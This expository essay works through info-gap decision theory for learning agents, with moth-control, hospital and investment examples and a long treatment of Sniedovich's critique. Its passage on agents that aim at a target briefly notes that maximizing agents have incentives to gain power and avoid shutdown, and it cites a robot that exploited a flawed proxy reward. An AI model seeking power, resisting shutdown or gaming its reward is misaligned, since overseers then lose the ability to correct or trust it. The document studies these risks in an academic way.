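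The robustness figure also covers only the errors the analyst has included. When Ben-Haim and colleagues also allow the 70% weight to be wrong, robustness falls. If the largest acceptable loss over two years is $3 billion, for instance, the robustness of never intervening drops from about 3.3 to 2.0, even though neither the policy nor the danger from the moth has changed.

### When the two functions agree

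The moth paper considers only protection against bad surprises, but the same figures give the opportuneness of each option. The smallest total loss in U(h) is f + ũ − hs. Setting this equal to the windfall loss gives

opportuneness = (estimated total loss − Lw) / error scale

or zero if the estimate is already at least as good as the windfall. For a windfall loss of $0.4 billion, the figure is (0.64 − 0.4)/0.55, or about 0.44, for intervening. For doing nothing it is (1.1 − 0.4)/0.2, or 3.5. An error of less than half a unit could make intervention that successful, while doing nothing would need an error of three and a half units. The less familiar option is much the more opportune.

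This holds for most windfalls, but the formula doesn't show one exception because it allows a large enough error to turn a loss into a gain. If the moth can't benefit anyone, intervening will always cost at least the $0.09 billion spent on the program. Only doing nothing could then keep the total loss to $0.05 billion, if the optimists were very nearly right.

Ben-Haim calls robustness and opportuneness sympathetic when a change can improve both, and antagonistic when improving one worsens the other. In the moth formulas, a lower estimated loss improves both. A larger error scale reduces robustness, because bad surprises can be worse, but improves opportuneness, because good ones can be better. Intervention has a lower estimated loss and a larger error scale than doing nothing. Both differences improve its opportuneness, but they have opposite effects on its robustness. If the policy maker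 can accept a loss of at most $1.2 billion, intervening is both more robust and more opportune. If the limit is $1.5 billion, intervening is still more opportune, but doing nothing is more robust.

In one example from Ben-Haim's lecture notes, robustness and opportuneness conflict completely. An investor divides a fixed budget among assets that all have the same estimated return. No division can improve the portfolio's estimated return, so the investor can change only its uncertainty, and every change that makes the portfolio more robust makes it less opportune. In most design problems the conflict is partial, and engineers can improve both up to a point before they have to choose between them.

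New evidence can also move robustness and opportuneness in opposite directions. Ben-Haim (2024) points out in *Evidence and uncertainty* that true evidence sometimes increases uncertainty by revealing an earlier error or unrecognized ignorance. If a study leaves an estimate unchanged but shows that the estimate's error scale was too small, the option becomes less robust and more opportune.

This makes it dangerous for an agent with many possible actions to rely on opportuneness. If several actions had the same estimated loss, an agent that ranked them by opportuneness alone would pick the one it knew least about. Ben-Haim and colleagues suggest that a government agency might rely on robustness if its goal is to prevent bad outcomes. Relying on robustness also seems right for an agent that people trust to avoid harm, though opportuneness could still help it choose among options that are all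 robust enough.

### A demonstrated routine and a new one

The invented hospital figures can also show how the calculation might work for a learning agent. They were 40 deaths per 100 patients under usual care (credible readings 38 to 43) and 35 under the new rule (28 to 50). Usual care corresponds to doing nothing about the moth, and the new rule to intervening. Info-gap sets can be lopsided, as these ranges are. If the sets match the credible readings at h = 1 and grow in proportion to h, then at horizon h usual care leads to between 40 − 2h and 40 + 3h deaths, and the new rule to between 35 − 7h and 35 + 15h.

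If at most 45 deaths are acceptable, usual care has a robustness of 5/3, or about 1.7, and the new rule has a robustness of 10/15, or about 0.7. The two are equally robust, at about 0.4, when the limit is 41.25 deaths. For a windfall of 30 deaths, the opportuneness is 5 for usual care and about 0.7 for the new rule. An agent that maximized robustness would keep to usual care unless the hospital set a limit below 41.25 deaths.

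The agent could also apply the new rule to only some patients. If it does so for a share w of them, the estimated number of deaths per 100 is 40 − 5w, and the largest number at horizon h is 40 − 5w + (3 + 12w)h. With a requirement of 45 deaths, the robustness of the mixture is

(5 + 5w) / (3 + 12w)

This robustness falls steadily as w rises, so the most robust share is zero. Under a strict enough requirement, such as 41 deaths, robustness rises steadily with w and the most robust share is 100%. Maximizing robustness therefore leads to a share of either zero or 100% here, as it did in the two-year moth problem.

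A partial departure results if the hospital instead demands a certain amount of robustness and lets the agent pursue the best estimate within that constraint. Ben-Haim designs a river pollution monitoring system this way, choosing the number of measurement sites and the alarm threshold to meet a demanded robustness. Suppose the hospital demands a robustness of 1 for its limit of 45 deaths. At h = 1, usual care leads to at most 43 deaths, which leaves room for 2 more. Moving all patients to the new rule would raise this maximum by 7, so the agent can move 2/7 of them, or about 29%. Anyone who accepts the inputs can check this stopping point, but it is very sensitive to the robustness demanded. At 0.7, the agent could move about 85% of patients, and at 1.5 only about 4%. The result also depends on the new rule's error scale, which is largely someone's guess when there are few records.

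### Whether a robustness of 1 is large

Ben-Haim and colleagues raise this question about their own example. For a largest acceptable loss of $1.1 billion, they put the robustness of intervening at 1, but counting the program's cost reduces it to 0.84. Either way, the loss stays acceptable only if the estimate is too low by no more than about one error scale. They argue that a policy maker who thinks errors of "a few" units are credible would want a robustness of perhaps 3 or 5. Doing nothing is then the more robust option, whatever the exact value of "a few", as long as it is more than 1.3.

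Estimates from the moth dispute give some idea of how large the errors were. In 2010 the US Department of Agriculture estimated that an uncontrolled moth would cost the country between $0.694 billion and $1.597 billion a year in lost production. In the units of the example, this range runs from 2.0 error scales below the estimate for doing nothing to 2.5 above it. An estimate from late 2007, which put crop losses at up to $2.6 billion, is 7.5 scales above, and the optimists' claim of no loss is 5.5 below. A robustness of 1 was small compared with that spread of expert opinion. There are no comparable figures for intervention, whose estimate is less certain.

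In most decisions about a new routine, such a history won't exist yet. Technion's *Value Judgments* (2020), a set of lecture notes, offers three ways to interpret a robustness figure. An analyst can compare it with the robustness of a familiar system that performs well, put it in proportion to a natural quantity in the problem, or consider how severe failure would be. The notes describe all three as reasoning by analogy. These methods can help an analyst judge whether a gain in robustness is significant, but the notes list "No solution" for deciding how safe a given level is in absolute terms.

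The notes also observe that people have to decide how large a probability of success is large enough, so info-gap theory is not alone in needing a judgment. That is fair, but a probability means the same thing in different problems. If a treatment is 95% likely to work, a hospital can expect about 5 failures in 100 similar cases, whereas a robustness of 3 can't be converted into an expected number of failures. Ben-Haim and colleagues suggest that the more robust option is often the more likely one to meet the requirement. In the moth example, this would hold if the errors of both options, each measured on its own scale, followed the same probability distribution. Nobody has the records to check this for a new routine.

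Someone must also choose the requirement, and in the moth case, changing it from $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion reverses the ranking. Ben-Haim accepts this. He writes in his lecture notes that the theory does not determine a unique rational decision, and in the abstract of his talk *Innovation Dilemmas* (2024), he calls the resolution of such dilemmas "never unambiguous". Critics object instead that the calculation is a worst-case rule under another name.

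### Use in learning agents

Little work from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply info-gap theory to learning agents. *Introduction to Quantitative Info-Gap Decision Theory* (Ben-Haim, 2026), a course outline, presents the same two functions with examples from environmental monitoring and military assessment. *Dilemmas of robustness, opportuneness and informativeness* (Ben-Haim, 2026) applies the theory to intelligence analysts, whose assertions tend to become less reliable as they become more informative.

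Work on fitting models is closer to the problem of imitation. Lecture slides from the Technion (2025) argue that the model that best fits the data has no robustness to errors in its structure, and that a model with a slightly worse fit can be good enough and more robust. An imitator is also a fitted model, so the argument may apply to it, but the example in the slides is about how far an object moves under a force. Ben-Haim and colleagues cite an earlier application, a 2006 study of neural networks that detect damage. Ben-Haim also covers the robustness of classifiers in his book from the same year and in later lecture notes (2020).

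*Paradox of Optimal Learning* (Ben-Haim and Cogan, 2023) is the nearest treatment of learning as a process. Ben-Haim and Cogan show that people usually can't know in advance which way of learning something takes the least effort if the right procedure depends on the answer. For example, explorers who want to measure a new cave must decide how much food to carry, but the right amount depends on the cave's depth. They see the same problem for an economic agent that departs from its apparently best action to learn about rewards, because how much it should experiment depends on the rewards it is trying to discover. Ben-Haim and Cogan propose choosing a procedure that will keep the effort acceptable over a wide range of possible answers. A hospital could plan a trial of a new routine this way by setting the largest number of patients it is willing to enroll and choosing the design that would give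 a clear result within that number over the widest range of possible effects.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents a learning agent that handles missing probabilities by applying maximin to a set of possible environments. The designers must choose which environments belong in the set, whereas an info-gap analyst expands the set until the requirement fails. The agent is a proof of concept for repeated choices in a situation that never changes, so it does not yet address long sequences of actions.

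## Choosing the result that counts as good enough

Info-gap theory lets the decision maker set the requirement, even though the choice of requirement can reverse the ranking of the options, as it did for the moth. The theory also assumes that people should protect an acceptable result against as much uncertainty as possible, though they could instead choose the option with the best estimated result. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defends robust satisficing as the standard of rational choice for people who lack meaningful probabilities.

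### The case for robust satisficing

Schwartz and colleagues' main example is a student with offers from half a dozen colleges. The usual advice is to list everything that matters, give each item a weight, score every college on each item and choose the college with the highest weighted total. Schwartz and colleagues point out that the scores are guesses, that a seventeen-year-old's priorities may change, and that people are bad at predicting their own feelings. Nobody can know in advance whether the student will get along with a roommate or whether the best biology professor will leave. Any probabilities the student assigned to these things would also be guesses.

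The student can instead ask how wrong the guesses could be before each college became unsatisfactory. In the paper's example, Brown has three biologists in the student's field and Swarthmore has one. If a biologist leaves Brown, two remain, and Brown's other strong programs would help if the student's interests changed. Brown is then the more robust choice, even if Swarthmore has the higher total score. Similarly, a saver who wants $1 million at retirement can look for the investment strategy that reaches it under the widest range of conditions, which may be very different from the strategy with the highest estimated return.

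Schwartz and colleagues regard robust satisficing as a practical shortcut when more research could supply the probabilities, and as the correct standard when no amount of research could. They accept that people will disagree about which decisions are of the second kind. They also see a use for it in some cases where probabilities exist. For example, several excellent colleges may be so close that nobody can tell which is best, yet differ a good deal in how well they would serve a student if things went wrong. Similarly, if a learning agent has nearly the same estimate for a familiar action and an unfamiliar one, it gains little by leaving the demonstrations and takes on more uncertainty.

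A critic could object that people who value confidence should include it in what they maximize. Schwartz and colleagues answer that confidence is a judgment made before the outcome, not part of it, since a saver can deposit cash in a bank but not confidence. Even if someone does include it, the new total still depends on estimates that may be wrong, and an analyst can calculate how robust each option is to those errors.

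### Three meanings of satisficing

Herbert Simon's satisficing means searching until an option is good enough. Thorstad, in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, describes a shopper who wants a ripe, unblemished, medium-sized apple for under three dollars a pound and buys the first one that qualifies. The rule saves effort, so it is useful only when time or attention is limited. A designer could also use it to limit directly how far an agent departs from demonstrated behavior. The agent would consider the most common demonstrated action first, then less common ones, and stop at the first whose estimated result met the requirement. It would depart no further than its estimates required, but it would have no protection against errors in those estimates.

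The philosopher Michael Slote uses "satisficing" for a permission to choose less than the best. Mogensen and Thorstad give the example of someone who sells a house for a large sum while knowing that they could get a higher price with no extra effort. On Slote's view, the sale can be rational because the sum is good enough. An agent with this permission could keep to demonstrated behavior even if it knew of something better.

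Robust satisficing compares all the available options at once and selects the most robust one, so it maximizes robustness, as Schwartz and colleagues openly acknowledge. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of info-gap theory, argues in *The satisficing vs optimizing debate* that the difference between satisficing and optimizing is a matter of style. Anyone can turn a satisficing problem into an optimization by scoring each satisfactory option 1 and every other option 0. He also asks why anyone should settle for 4.25% interest on a deposit when 4.75% is available. Mogensen and Thorstad answer this second complaint by suggesting that being robustly satisfactory could be necessary for a rational choice without being sufficient, so people can still reject a plainly worse option on other grounds.

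The first complaint matters in practice because an agent that picks the most robust of hundreds of actions will tend to pick actions whose error scales are too small, just as an agent that picks the best estimate tends to pick lucky estimates. Suppose an action appears only twice in the records and both patients happened to do equally well. An error scale based on past variation would be zero, and the action's robustness would be infinite as long as its estimate met the requirement. Designers would need to set a minimum error scale for rare actions.

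### How the requirement sets the stopping point

Let x be the share of cases that an agent handles in the new way. With the moth figures, in billions of dollars, the estimated loss falls from 1.1 when x is 0 to 0.64 when x is 1, so it equals 1.1 − 0.46x. If the error scale is the average of the two original scales, weighted by share, it equals 0.2 + 0.35x. The robustness of a share x is then

(Lc − 1.1 + 0.46x) / (0.2 + 0.35x)

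For any given Lc, this fraction either only rises or only falls as x goes from 0 to 1, so the most robust share is always 0 or 1, as with the hospital's mixture of routines. It switches from 1 to 0 at the crossing point, where Lc is about 1.36.

An intermediate share can be best if uncertainty grows slowly at first. This could happen if a hospital begins with the patients whose treatment would change least, or if a new routine has side effects that build up only when everyone uses it. Suppose the error scale is 0.2 + 0.35x². It has the same values as before at x = 0 and x = 1, but moving the last tenth of cases adds nineteen times as much to it as moving the first tenth.

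| Largest acceptable loss, Lc | Best x if the scale is 0.2 + 0.35x | Best x if the scale is 0.2 + 0.35x² | Robustness at that second x | Robustness at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.57 | 1.15 | 0.50 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 0.35 | 1.90 | 1.50 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.14 | 4.66 | 4.50 |

The more loss the government can accept, the less the agent should depart from the old way. This follows from maximizing robustness. Under a strict requirement, even a small error in the estimate for the old way would lead to an unacceptable loss, so the agent needs the improvement that the new way offers. Under a loose requirement, the old way's estimated loss is already well below the limit, so only a large error could cause a failure, and using the new way more would increase the loss from a large error.

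To protect against errors of up to h scales, the agent must allow for a loss equal to the estimated loss plus h times the error scale. A small increase in x lowers the estimated loss at a rate of 0.46 and raises the error scale at a rate of 0.7x. At the best intermediate share, the two effects on the total cancel, so 0.46 = h × 0.7x. A looser requirement allows a larger h, which makes the best x smaller.

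The direction reverses if designers demand a fixed amount of robustness and let the agent choose the option with the best estimated result that meets it. With the error scale 0.2 + 0.35x and a demanded robustness of 2, the agent can move up to 42% of cases when Lc is 1.6 and up to 83% when it is 1.7. A designer who raises Lc to give an agent more freedom could therefore get the opposite result if the agent maximizes robustness instead.

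The shape of the error scale matters as much as the requirement. When Lc is 1.4, the best share is zero with one shape and 35% with the other, and there may be no records for determining which shape is right until someone has tried the new way. The effect of a mistake also varies. When Lc is 2.0, departing by the best amount increases robustness only from 4.50 to 4.66, so an agent that only copied would lose little.

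### Where the requirement might come from

The simplest way to decide what counts as good enough is to set an absolute floor. Ben-Haim and colleagues suggest that a public agency or a legislature could judge the largest acceptable loss from the moth. Such a floor doesn't depend on which options are available, but it may be out of reach. If the government insisted on a loss of at most $0.5 billion, every value of x would have zero robustness, and the calculation wouldn't help to choose among them.

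For an agent that learns from demonstrations, the demonstrators' own performance is an obvious alternative, but "do at least as well as the demonstrators" has two meanings. It could mean matching the result estimated from their records. In the moth example, this sets Lc at 1.1, so copying has zero robustness. The agent should then switch completely to the new way, or use it for 76% of cases if the error scale grows with x². It could also mean doing no worse than copying would have done under the same conditions. An agent that copies perfectly always meets this requirement, however bad conditions become, so copying has unlimited robustness. Any departure has a robustness of only about 0.6, so under this meaning the agent should keep copying.

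Adding a margin would relax the first meaning by letting the government accept a loss slightly above the old estimate. The new way remains the more robust of the two until the margin reaches about $0.26 billion, so the result depends on the margin someone chooses.

An option can also count as good enough if it performs nearly as well as the best one available. The difference between the two is called regret. Researchers at the RAND Corporation often use regret in Robust Decision Making, a method that tests policies in many simulated futures. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a RAND study that compared carbon taxes, subsidies for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two, using 1,611 sets of assumptions to represent plausible futures. The combination could do better than taxes alone if, for instance, people could learn about a technology by adopting it. Regret is useful when nobody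 knows what level of performance is achievable, because it can still separate better policies from worse ones when all of them miss an absolute target. Its supporters also say that it helps decision makers avoid choices that will look foolish in retrospect. Zeelenberg, in *Robust Satisficing via Regret Minimization*, proposes that people may satisfice robustly in everyday life by trying to avoid regret. Mogensen and Thorstad could find no RAND guidance on how small regret must be for an option to be good enough.

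A law or a profession can also supply the requirement. In medicine, courts usually ask whether a doctor acted as a competent practitioner would have, which tests conduct rather than results. An agent held to this standard would mostly have to do what its demonstrators already do. A building code may instead require a result, such as the load a floor must carry, regardless of how earlier builders worked. Both kinds of standard have the advantage that an agent's designers can't quietly change them to suit the agent.

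### Fixed thresholds and the list of options

Mogensen and Thorstad use voting theory to argue for a fixed threshold rather than regret. They treat each probability distribution that the evidence allows as a voter. In approval voting, each voter supports every option it finds satisfactory, not just its favorite as in plurality voting, and the option with the most support wins. They see robust satisficing as a form of approval voting.

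In their example, 60% of voters favor a combined tax and subsidy and 40% favor a tax alone, so the combined policy wins. If the ballot then includes two versions of the combined policy, one with a more generous subsidy, its supporters may split evenly between them. The tax-only policy would then win under plurality voting with 40%, although no voter likes it more than before. Under approval voting, most voters who approve of one version would presumably approve of the other, so adding the second version would not help the tax-only policy.

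Approval voting has this protection only if the standard for approval stays the same when the list of options changes. A standard based on regret can change with the list. Suppose three treatments would lead to the following deaths per 100 patients under five equally weighted readings of the evidence.

| Reading | Treatment A | Treatment B | Treatment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 44 | 36 |
| 2 | 40 | 44 | 36 |
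| 3 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| 5 | 44 | 40 | 50 |

Suppose a treatment is good enough if it leads to at most three more deaths than the best one available. With only A and B available, A is good enough on four readings and B on three, so A wins. If C is added, A is no longer good enough on the first two readings, which leaves A good enough on two, B on three and C on two. B now wins, although nobody has learned anything new about A or B. With a fixed threshold of 43 deaths, A wins whether or not C is available.

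An agent's designers might split "start vasopressin early" into five dose bands. If the requirement is fixed, the split can't change the robustness of the other actions. It can still affect the result indirectly, because each of the five new actions has fewer records than the original and perhaps a larger error scale.

Mogensen and Thorstad add that regret is a poor way to identify catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if they discovered at the same time that they could no longer prevent it. Yet regret would be zero, because every policy would have led to the same outcome.

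They acknowledge that their case is incomplete, because they compare approval voting mainly with plurality voting, and some other method that needs no threshold may be better than both. They consider this the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing in this way. Counting readings also requires some way to weigh them, which may bring probabilities back in. Finally, the protection comes from scoring each option without reference to the others. Maximin and expected value do this too, so the argument supports a fixed threshold over regret much more clearly than satisficing over maximizing.

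### Whether every threshold is arbitrary

A fixed threshold may still be in the wrong place. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), Sniedovich objects that Schwartz and colleagues provide no method for deciding what is good enough. He argues that nobody can set the requirement sensibly without knowing how much robustness they would give up to meet it, yet the requirement is an input to the theory. A threshold also treats all failures alike, so if the largest acceptable loss is $1.2 billion, a loss of $5 billion counts the same as a loss of $1.21 billion. Thorstad acknowledges that decision makers may well prefer a slight failure to a severe one, and that a robustness figure doesn't reflect this preference.

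Some thresholds exist whether or not anyone chooses them. A beam breaks above a certain load, and an animal that finds too little food starves. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that a business could aim for a return that compares well with its competitors', since that may decide whether it survives. It makes sense to aim to stay on the right side of such a threshold, but many decisions don't have one. In the hospital example, 46 deaths are worse than 45 only by one death. Running out of intensive-care beds might be a real threshold, but avoiding that is a different requirement from keeping deaths below a limit.

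Plotting robustness against every possible requirement, as in the moth example, answers much of Sniedovich's objection, because the policy maker can see the trade-off before deciding. This works well with two options, since the policy maker only has to judge which side of the crossing point the acceptable loss is on. But when the agent can choose any x and the error scale grows with x², each requirement has its own best x, and the curve gives a range of limits. A designer who has seen the curve can also pick the requirement that allows the departure they already wanted. Asking the people who would bear the loss to set the requirement beforehand would prevent this, but they would have to decide without seeing the trade-off.

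Thorstad's work suggests a third reply. He interprets info-gap theory and similar methods as heuristics, meaning procedures for making decisions rather than definitions of what makes a decision right. Someone who believes that the right acts are those with the highest expected value might still do better by acting out of love for their family than by calculating. Similarly, an institution might get better results from a simple method than from a detailed probability model that it can't build reliably. Thorstad is answering people who ask why institutions don't just maximize expected utility, and others who say the methods are nothing new. His answer can be extended to thresholds, because a rule of thumb can work well with a rough cutoff, as the apple shopper's does.

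However, relying on a heuristic requires evidence that it usually works. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that there is little such evidence for long-term policy, because nobody has yet seen the results. An agent that makes the same kind of decision hundreds of times a month could build up a record much sooner. Thorstad also argues that Simon's rule may not suit institutions, because groups may find it hard to agree on how much of each good would be satisfactory. Robust satisficing requires much the same agreement.

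### Agents that aim at a target

Some researchers give an agent a goal that specifies what counts as enough. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), designers give the agent an aspiration set, a range of acceptable values for one or more measures of the result. The agent uses a model of its environment to find policies whose expected totals fall within the set, and uses further performance and safety criteria to choose among them. It never combines the measures into a single score, so the people who define the set decide the trade-offs.

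A target can have an upper limit as well as a lower one, which matters when the proxy reward is flawed. Carey's hopping robot fell over because it maximized its forward lean. A minimum lean as the target would not have prevented this, because the maximum lean also meets it. A target range based on the better human attempts would have excluded the maximum.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives broader reasons to consider such designs. If rational agents don't have to maximize expected utility, designers can build agents that don't. Maximizers may push toward one outcome before people have decided which they prefer. Maximizers also have an incentive, for a wide range of goals, to gain power and avoid being shut down.

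Critics reply with coherence arguments. They claim that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility may make a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards, so it will face pressure from its environment to become a maximizer. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues that agents with absolute constraints need not behave irrationally and won't face this pressure. Such constraints forbid certain acts however much value they would produce. His argument concerns forbidden acts, so it doesn't automatically apply to an agent with a target.

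A more immediate problem is that an agent can meet an average target in dangerous ways. If the target is an average blood pressure of 65, a policy that leaves half the patients at 30 and half at 100 meets it exactly. The further safety criteria have to exclude such policies, and one criterion could be closeness to the demonstrations. Without a criterion like this, the target limits how high a score the agent seeks but not how far the agent departs from demonstrated behavior to reach that score.

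Decision transformers keep the target closer to the demonstrations. These models learn from records to predict the next action given the total score that will be reached, and a user then requests a score. If the requested score is within the recorded range, the model acts like the demonstrators who achieved it, but it has to extrapolate if the score is higher. Even a modest request can fail if the demonstrators knew something the model doesn't. In the tiger problem, every demonstration earned 10 points, so a model asked for 10 points will still choose a door at random.

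## Testing whether a robustness figure means anything

Once the requirement is set, an info-gap analyst ranks the options by how wrong the estimates could be before each option fails to meet it. Moshe Sniedovich has argued since 2006 that this ranking is a familiar worst-case rule in new notation. He also argues that it cannot handle deep uncertainty, because it covers only values near an estimate. That objection is especially serious for a learning agent, whose estimates are poorest for the actions its demonstrators rarely took.

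### A worst-case rule in new notation

To show that info-gap robustness is an instance of maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, redefines the choice and the payoff. The decision maker picks an option q and also a number h, which amounts to a claim that the option can withstand errors of that size. An imaginary opponent, traditionally called Nature, then picks the truth u from anywhere in U(h). The payoff is h if the requirement holds and zero if it fails. The decision maker therefore looks for

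the maximum over q and h of the minimum over u in U(h) of h × [L(q, u) ≤ Lc]

where the bracket equals 1 if the inequality is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose the largest acceptable loss from the moth is $1.2 billion. If the decision maker does nothing, the highest h they can safely claim is 0.5, because at any higher claim Nature can find a loss above the limit and reduce the payoff to zero. If they intervene, the highest safe claim is about 1.02. Maximin therefore selects intervening, with a payoff equal to its robustness. The same reasoning works for any options and any requirement, since Nature can defeat a claim of h only if U(h) contains a truth that violates the requirement.

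Sniedovich also identifies info-gap robustness with the radius of stability, the distance from a system's normal setting to the nearest point at which it becomes unstable. Replacing "unstable" with "unacceptable" in this definition gives info-gap robustness. In *Review 2-2022*, Sniedovich (2022) quotes uses of the term "radius of stability" from 1957 and 1962, and a 1987 description of it as how far one can strain a system before it begins to break down.

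These derivations refute the claim in Ben-Haim's 2006 book that the theory is "radically different from all current theories" of decision under uncertainty. They don't show that the theory gives the same advice as maximin in practice. *Info-Gap Economics* (Ben-Haim 2008) points out that a person who uses maximin to limit losses must first know how large the errors can be. Robustness requires no such knowledge, because it measures how much error a decision can tolerate, not how much error there is.

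The two rules can also lead to different choices. Suppose the policy maker believes that no estimate is off by more than three error scales. The worst loss is then $1.70 billion for doing nothing and $2.29 billion for intervening, so maximin favors doing nothing. But if the policy maker needs to keep the loss to $1.2 billion, robustness favors intervening. Ben-Haim accepts that the robust choice could turn out worse if the errors are large.

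Sniedovich and Ben-Haim are both right about the mathematics. Sniedovich's equivalence holds when the payoff is h, and Ben-Haim's difference appears when the payoff is money. They still disagree about whether leaving out the size of the possible errors is a strength.

### Safe near the estimate

Sniedovich thinks it is a weakness. He proves in a second theorem that enlarging the set of possibilities does not change the highest robustness, as long as the set already extends slightly beyond the point where the most robust option fails. For example, at a requirement of $1.2 billion, intervening has a robustness of 1.02 whether the worst conceivable loss is $2 billion or $200 billion. He concludes that the theory ignores the severity of the uncertainty.

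An invented example shows what this can cost. A hospital must choose between two dosing rules, and both depend on an estimate of how quickly patients clear a drug. Rule A is adequate if the truth is within 2 units of the estimate, and nowhere else. Rule B fails only if the truth is between 1 and 1.1 units away. A has a robustness of 2 and B has a robustness of 1, so info-gap theory prefers A. How often each rule would work depends on the errors:

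| Errors in the estimate | Rule A adequate | Rule B adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread up to 2 units either way | 100% | 95% |
| Evenly spread up to 10 units either way | 20% | 99% |
| Evenly spread up to 100 units either way | 2% | 99.9% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 99.99% | 98.2% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Normal, standard deviation 3 | 49.5% | 97.5% |

A is better when the estimate is good, but B is much better when it is poor. Info-gap theory ranks A above B in every row, including the rows that look most like deep uncertainty. Ordinary maximin doesn't favor B either. If errors can reach 10 units, both rules can fail, and maximin ranks them equally if the failures are equally bad. To prefer B, an analyst has to consider how many possibilities each rule handles, or how likely they are.

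Options like B cannot arise when the loss rises steadily with the error, as in the moth example. In that case, if an error breaks the requirement, every larger error does too, so the robustness figure marks the end of the safe range. B's narrow gap requires an outcome that gets worse and then better again as the error grows, which could happen if two drugs interact only at certain concentrations.

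Even without gaps, the ranking depends on the estimates at the center of the analysis. Sniedovich gives the example of an investor who divides a budget between two assets and needs a value of at least 10. If the estimated values are 16 and 14, the most robust division puts 60% in the first asset and has a robustness of about 7.2. If the estimates are 20 and 20, the most robust division puts half in each and has a robustness of 14.1. As the first estimate rises from 10 to 20 and the second falls from 20 to 10, the most robust share of the first asset goes from zero to 100%. An investor whose estimates are guesses has no reason to trust any one of these answers. Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* applies the maxim "garbage in, garbage out" to the whole method.

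The moth estimates are similarly unstable. If only the estimate for doing nothing changes, to the low end of the US Department of Agriculture's range ($0.694 billion), the crossing point falls from $1.36 billion to about $0.72 billion. With the high end ($1.597 billion), it rises to about $2.14 billion.

Ben-Haim replied in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012) that starting from an estimate does not make the theory local. An analyst should have confidence in the decision only near the estimate if robustness is small, but over a wide range if it is large. This is a fair answer when losses rise steadily and the analyst can tell a large robustness from a small one. But judging whether a robustness of 2 is large requires some idea of how big the errors might be, which is close to the knowledge Ben-Haim says people lack. The reply also doesn't help with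 rule B, whose low figure reflects one narrow gap.

Sniedovich argues that if the estimate is good enough to make the results reliable, the uncertainty was not severe. Hospital records usually fall between severe uncertainty and reliable estimates, because they support good estimates for common treatments and poor ones for rare treatments. A robustness figure is therefore more trustworthy for a small variation on a common treatment than for something no doctor has tried.

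### When more robust means more likely to succeed

Ben-Haim's other defense is that robustness can stand in for the probability of success. If raising robustness never lowers that probability, a decision maker can maximize it without knowing its value. He calls a result showing that this condition holds a proxy theorem.

He explains the idea with a case in which the decision maker knows exactly what will happen without a change. For an agent, this means knowing the result of copying the demonstrators. Copying is certain to succeed if that result meets the requirement. Otherwise it is certain to fail, and any alternative is at least as likely to succeed. The agent can therefore choose correctly in either case without any probabilities for the alternative.

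Ben-Haim proves two more general versions. One applies when only one quantity is uncertain and the loss rises steadily with it under every option. Each option is then safe only up to some cutoff. The more robust option has the higher cutoff, so it succeeds whenever the less robust one does, whatever the probabilities are. This theorem doesn't cover the two dosing rules because of the gap in B.

The moth problem also falls outside it, because each option has its own uncertain loss. It needs the other version, in which the loss equals the estimate plus the error scale times a random error, ζ. The loss is acceptable if

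ζ ≤ (Lc − estimated total loss) / error scale

and the right-hand side is the robustness. If ζ has the same probability distribution for every option, higher robustness means a probability of success that is at least as high. Ben-Haim calls this the standardization condition. The analyst doesn't have to know the distribution, but the estimates and error scales must be right relative to the true errors.

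With a requirement of $1.5 billion, doing nothing has a robustness of 2.0 and intervening about 1.56. If ζ is a standard normal variable for both, their probabilities of success are 97.7% and 94.1%, so the robustness ranking is correct. If the true spread of errors for intervening is 0.30 but the analyst still uses 0.55, the robustness figures stay the same, even though intervening now has a 99.8% chance of success and is the better option. The condition can also fail if one option has rare, very large errors that the other lacks, or if an estimate is biased.

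Requirements with both an upper and a lower limit are another exception, as Ben-Haim himself shows. Suppose a patient's blood pressure must stay between 65 and 85. One treatment has an estimated result of 75 with an error scale of 5, so its robustness is 2. Another has an estimate of 80 and a scale of 2.6, so its robustness is about 1.9. With normal errors, the first succeeds 95.4% of the time and the second 97.3%, because the first can miss on either side while the second is very unlikely to fall below 65. Ben-Haim advises decision makers to settle which direction of error matters more and calculate robustness for that side alone, but a doctor often can't ignore either side.

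Some indirect evidence suggests that robust choices succeed. Ben-Haim cites studies in which foraging animals and investors appear to behave like robust satisficers, and argues that competition would have eliminated them if they made poor bets. But animals and investors repeat similar choices many times, so selection or experience can correct their error scales. An agent considering an action that its demonstrators never took has had no such correction.

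### How much depends on the error scale

Since the proxy result requires correct error scales, an analyst should check how the ranking changes when they are wrong. In the moth example, changing only the scale for intervening, originally 0.55, moves the requirement at which the two options are equally robust:

| Error scale for intervening | Crossing point, in billions of dollars | Robustness at the crossing |
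|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.94 | 9.2 |
| 0.30 | 2.02 | 4.6 |
| 0.40 | 1.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.55 | 1.36 | 1.3 |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.8 |

A policy maker who can accept a loss of up to $2 billion should intervene if the scale is 0.30 but do nothing if it is 0.55. Both values seem defensible for a program that nobody had tried at this size before.

If neither past data nor expert judgment can supply an error scale, Ben-Haim and colleagues measure errors as fractions of the estimated losses. The scale for intervening already equals its estimated loss, so this rule changes only the scale for doing nothing, from 0.20 to 1.10. Intervening then has both the lower estimate and the smaller scale, which makes it more robust at every requirement it can meet. This removes the innovation dilemma without any new evidence about the moth.

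This fallback would be dangerous for an agent that searches among many actions. The fallback gives the smallest error scale to the action with the lowest estimated loss. Among rarely tried actions, the lowest estimate is often low by chance, so the agent would treat its most suspect estimates as its most reliable.

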